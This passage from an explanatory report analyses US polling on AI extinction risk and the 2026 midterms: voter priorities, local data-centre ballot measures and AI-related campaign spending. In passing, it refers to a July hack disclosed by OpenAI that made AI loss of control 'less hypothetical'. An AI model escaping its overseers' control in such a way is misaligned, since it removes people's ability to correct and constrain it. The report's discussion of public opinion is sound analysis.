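Direct experience with AI may also have raised concern. In April 2023, 63 percent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36 percent overall. But use alone cannot have raised concern by much, because far more people were using AI by 2026 and overall concern was no higher. Heavy users are also more likely to read about AI, so their concern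 may come from what they read.

Coverage is more likely to have caused the rise in unprompted awareness than the changes in prompted concern. To name AI in answer to an open question, people must already connect it with extinction, and few would do so without having heard the idea from someone. In the Observatory's earlier tests, more people named AI after reading an article or watching a video about the risk, which shows that exposure can have this effect, at least for a few minutes. People can say they are "somewhat concerned" without having heard of the risk before. In 2015, when very few newspapers covered the subject regularly, 44 percent of Americans already said they were worried.

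The September polls cannot show much about what shaped people's views, because pollsters were reacting to the same news as the public. Public First began interviewing for *Politico* on 13 September, five days after Coxon's posts, and there is no August poll with the same question. Researchers would need to question the same people before and after a big story to find out whether coverage changes minds.

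The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has the beginnings of such a study. It asked a random-sample panel of about 1,300 adults the same core questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). In the first round, 17 percent expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade and 42 percent expected it to be bad (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). Most of the interviews took place before the July hack became public, and all of them before Coxon resigned. If the centre asks the same people again, it could see whether those who followed the September news changed their minds more than those who missed it.

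## Why concern about extinction rarely became a voting issue

Most people who expect AI to destroy humanity vote on other issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27 percent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. The 25 percent in the title thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

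Subtracting 25 from 27 leaves about 2 percent of voters, or some 60 people in the sample, who both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two priorities. They were roughly one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely. Among the remaining 73 percent of voters, about one in eighteen ranked AI that high, which accounts for the other 4 points of the 6. So people who expected extinction were barely more likely than everyone else to treat AI as a priority. Because the published figures are rounded, the overlap could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points, and there may be no difference. Most of the voters who put AI in their top two were presumably concerned about something else, such as jobs.

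"Don't care" is too strong, though. A voter who ranked AI third, behind prices and health care, would count as not caring.

### Four explanations

Lakshya Jain, who runs political polling for the magazine The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationally, would be unpopular, but they gave little indication of how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. His own poll offers some support for this view. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which The Argument describes as the two most exposed to AI. However, those are only two industries, and factory jobs had political defenders long before AI chatbots existed.

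The comparison with abortion is also limited because nobody can vote after an extinction. Only a smaller disaster could do for AI what the court's decision did for abortion, and Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis. The hack that OpenAI disclosed in July was at most a mild version, since it made loss of control less hypothetical but did not harm ordinary voters.

A second explanation is that worried voters see nothing they can do. None of these pollsters seems to have asked about that, but the two main parties' positions provide indirect evidence. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). On average, Republicans and Democrats scored similarly on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres, where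 Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Fear of extinction therefore gave voters little reason to prefer either party, unlike opposition to data centres. This cannot be the whole explanation, because people can call AI the country's biggest problem without having a candidate in mind.

Survey answers also have no consequences for the people who give them. If 27 percent of voters firmly expected AI to kill everyone, that belief should have changed their priorities more than it did. Other answers in the poll don't seem firm either. Voters said they would support a universal basic income if AI caused widespread problems, but the magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that this could mean giving everyone $15,000 or $50,000. But naming a top issue has no consequences either, so that answer isn't obviously the more sincere one. Respondents who pictured extinction in the distant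 future could also reasonably worry about paying rent first.

The last explanation is that people feel other problems every day. Most of the leading issues before the November midterm elections were problems of this kind. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue, and most were concerned about the price of petrol and groceries. Saad (2026) reported for Gallup in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, health care and the war with Iran ranked highest.

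About three in ten voters in the AP poll chose the state of democracy, an issue remote from daily life. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) likewise found that clear majorities of both parties' voters considered the future of democracy very important to their vote. Voters evidently will rank a large, abstract danger high. Politicians have spent years telling them that the other side threatens democracy, whereas prominent American politicians began arguing loudly about AI and extinction only about eight weeks before the election. The lack of a long political fight over AI may therefore matter more than the risk's distance from daily life.

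### Did the autumn's news change priorities?

No pollster appears to have asked the same question about priorities before and after September 2026, so any comparison is rough. In the spring, 6 percent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93 percent expected inflation and the cost of living to be, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

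*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects two of the October polls in the table below, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites a third, by NBC News. The Republican polling firm Cygnal asked its question after the election. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, gave the result on a panel, which Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The exit-poll figure is from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups trying to influence AI policy.

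| Poll, 2026 | What people chose | Share choosing AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Two top issues | 6% |
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, November | What drove their vote | 1% |
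| NBC News exit poll, November | Whether the issue was a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |

The fall from 6 percent in early summer to 3 percent in October is probably not real. The Argument's respondents could name two issues, so if all of them did, AI received 3 percent of the answers, the same as in the Reuters and NBC polls. The polls show no sign that weeks of news about extinction moved AI up voters' list of issues, although they would not reveal a rise of about a point. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes another survey, by AP and NORC, that put living costs well ahead of AI.

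AI may still have become more important to voters over a longer period. Hashim and colleagues found it remarkable that AI ranked above education in the Reuters poll, because AI had affected almost nobody's vote at the previous election. Reason makes the same point about data centres. Neither source gives a 2024 figure, but few people would dispute that it was close to zero.

The exit poll seems to contradict all the others, but it did not ask people to rank issues, and a voter could have called ten different issues major factors. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. This is more careful than the account in Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours building data centres, which took the poll to mean that a majority of voters considered them "a top issue".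 Concern about data centres is also a poor measure of concern about extinction, because pollsters could not distinguish a voter who ticked "major factor" out of fear of superintelligence from one who ticked it because their electricity bill had doubled.

### Forty local votes out of forty-one

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Mills reported that they approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review requirement, though the magazine Reason, writing the day after the election, counted two results in the industry's favour. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, according to a Semafor article quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Perry, Ohio, put financial and operational conditions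 on large developers seeking tax breaks.

These results show that people will vote against the AI industry when they get the chance. They are much weaker evidence of concern about extinction, because residents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and damage to the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used for spying on them. When he explained that data centres also run services such as Netflix, participants replied that Netflix already worked fine.

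The timing also counts against fear of extinction as the cause of opposition to data centres. Newsweek notes that seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they opposed an AI data centre in their own community. That was two months before the July hack and four months before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. EconoTimes cites a later poll that found nearly the same share, 72 percent.

Wider fears about AI may have had some influence, but they were more general than a fear that AI will kill everyone. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor on the same panel as Buchanan, thought that general anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings, and that executives' public warnings about jobs and other risks had added to that anxiety. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were not angry about any one thing AI had done, but felt that the world was "spinning faster" and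 slipping out of their control.

The figure of forty out of forty-one also makes the country look more united than it is, because measures like these tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organised against a project. But Persily saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted, which is unusual for any issue in 2026.

Votes about electricity bills could slow AI development. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. However, a company that cannot build in Ohio may build in another state or country, and a town's ban does not make a model safer.

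### What the campaign money bought

Gage counted $72.3 million in spending on the elections by groups focused on AI. About $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules or less political power for AI companies. Safety campaigners' side had more money in these elections, although they often describe themselves as outspent. Part of that advantage came from the $40 million Anthropic had given to one of their organisations.

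The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the main industry network, Leading the Future. Gage lists three competitive races that the network entered and lost, while Hashim counts only one, the Senate race in South Carolina. The Democrat Annie Andrews won that race against the sitting senator, Darline Graham, whom she nicknamed "Data Center Darline". Andrews's advertisements accused Graham of caring more about the president's data centre than about the cost of living, so even this defeat was largely about money.

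The safety network Public First (which shares its name with the London polling firm) supported candidates from both parties, and its results are more informative. Of the nine candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost, so party predicted eight of the nine results. If voters had been rewarding candidates for their views on AI safety, the Republicans in such a well-funded network should have done better. In one Florida district, the network's Republican lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat with the industry's support.

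Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against a total of ten politicians they considered too close to the industry, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups targeted. All ten lost, and nine were Republicans. Gage warns that it is hard to separate the groups' influence from the national swing, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day.

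Newsweek's finding that lawmakers who favoured faster AI adoption were the most likely to lose has a similar weakness. Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated, 13 had booster scores, but this means little without knowing what share of the Republicans who kept their seats also had them. If the shares were similar, the finding is no evidence that positions on AI affected the results.

Advertising shows what the campaigns thought would work. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to the Semafor article. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects Democrats spent most on advertising, just ahead of crime, as Hashim and colleagues reported. A favourite attack was that Republicans had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers. The same article mentions one advertisement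 about extinction, in Montana, in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause it.

The advertisements about data centres may not even have helped. Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising did worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the subject no longer set Democrats apart. Alternatively, Democrats may have used the subject mainly in districts that were harder for them to win.

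### How much AI mattered to the result

Hashim, who edits Transformer, concluded that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also thought anger over data centres had helped them. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points to Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won governorships that Republicans had long held.

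These judgements differ less than they seem to, because AI could have added to voters' anger about prices and corruption without being the reason many of them changed sides. But Democrats won so heavily almost everywhere that Hashim's more modest conclusion is easier to defend. None of these writers attributes the result to fear of extinction.

Brad Carson, who leads Public First as well as ARI, argues that campaigners don't need a majority because politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues add that gun safety and abortion have swung elections without being among most voters' top five issues. The Argument's poll suggests that about 2 percent of the electorate both expected extinction and ranked AI near the top of their concerns, which is enough to decide a very close race. But these voters could decide it only if the candidates disagreed about the risk and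 the voters were willing to switch parties or would otherwise have stayed home. Hardly any candidate in 2026 offered voters a choice about superintelligence, whereas opponents of abortion had a party that promised them something specific.

Because AI extinction risk is a low priority for voters, a politician who ignores it has little to fear at the next election. Voters would not necessarily object to a law, though. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug manufacturers. Hashim still expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, mainly because the Democrats will have large majorities and the industry's campaign money now looks less frightening, although President Trump would have to sign it.
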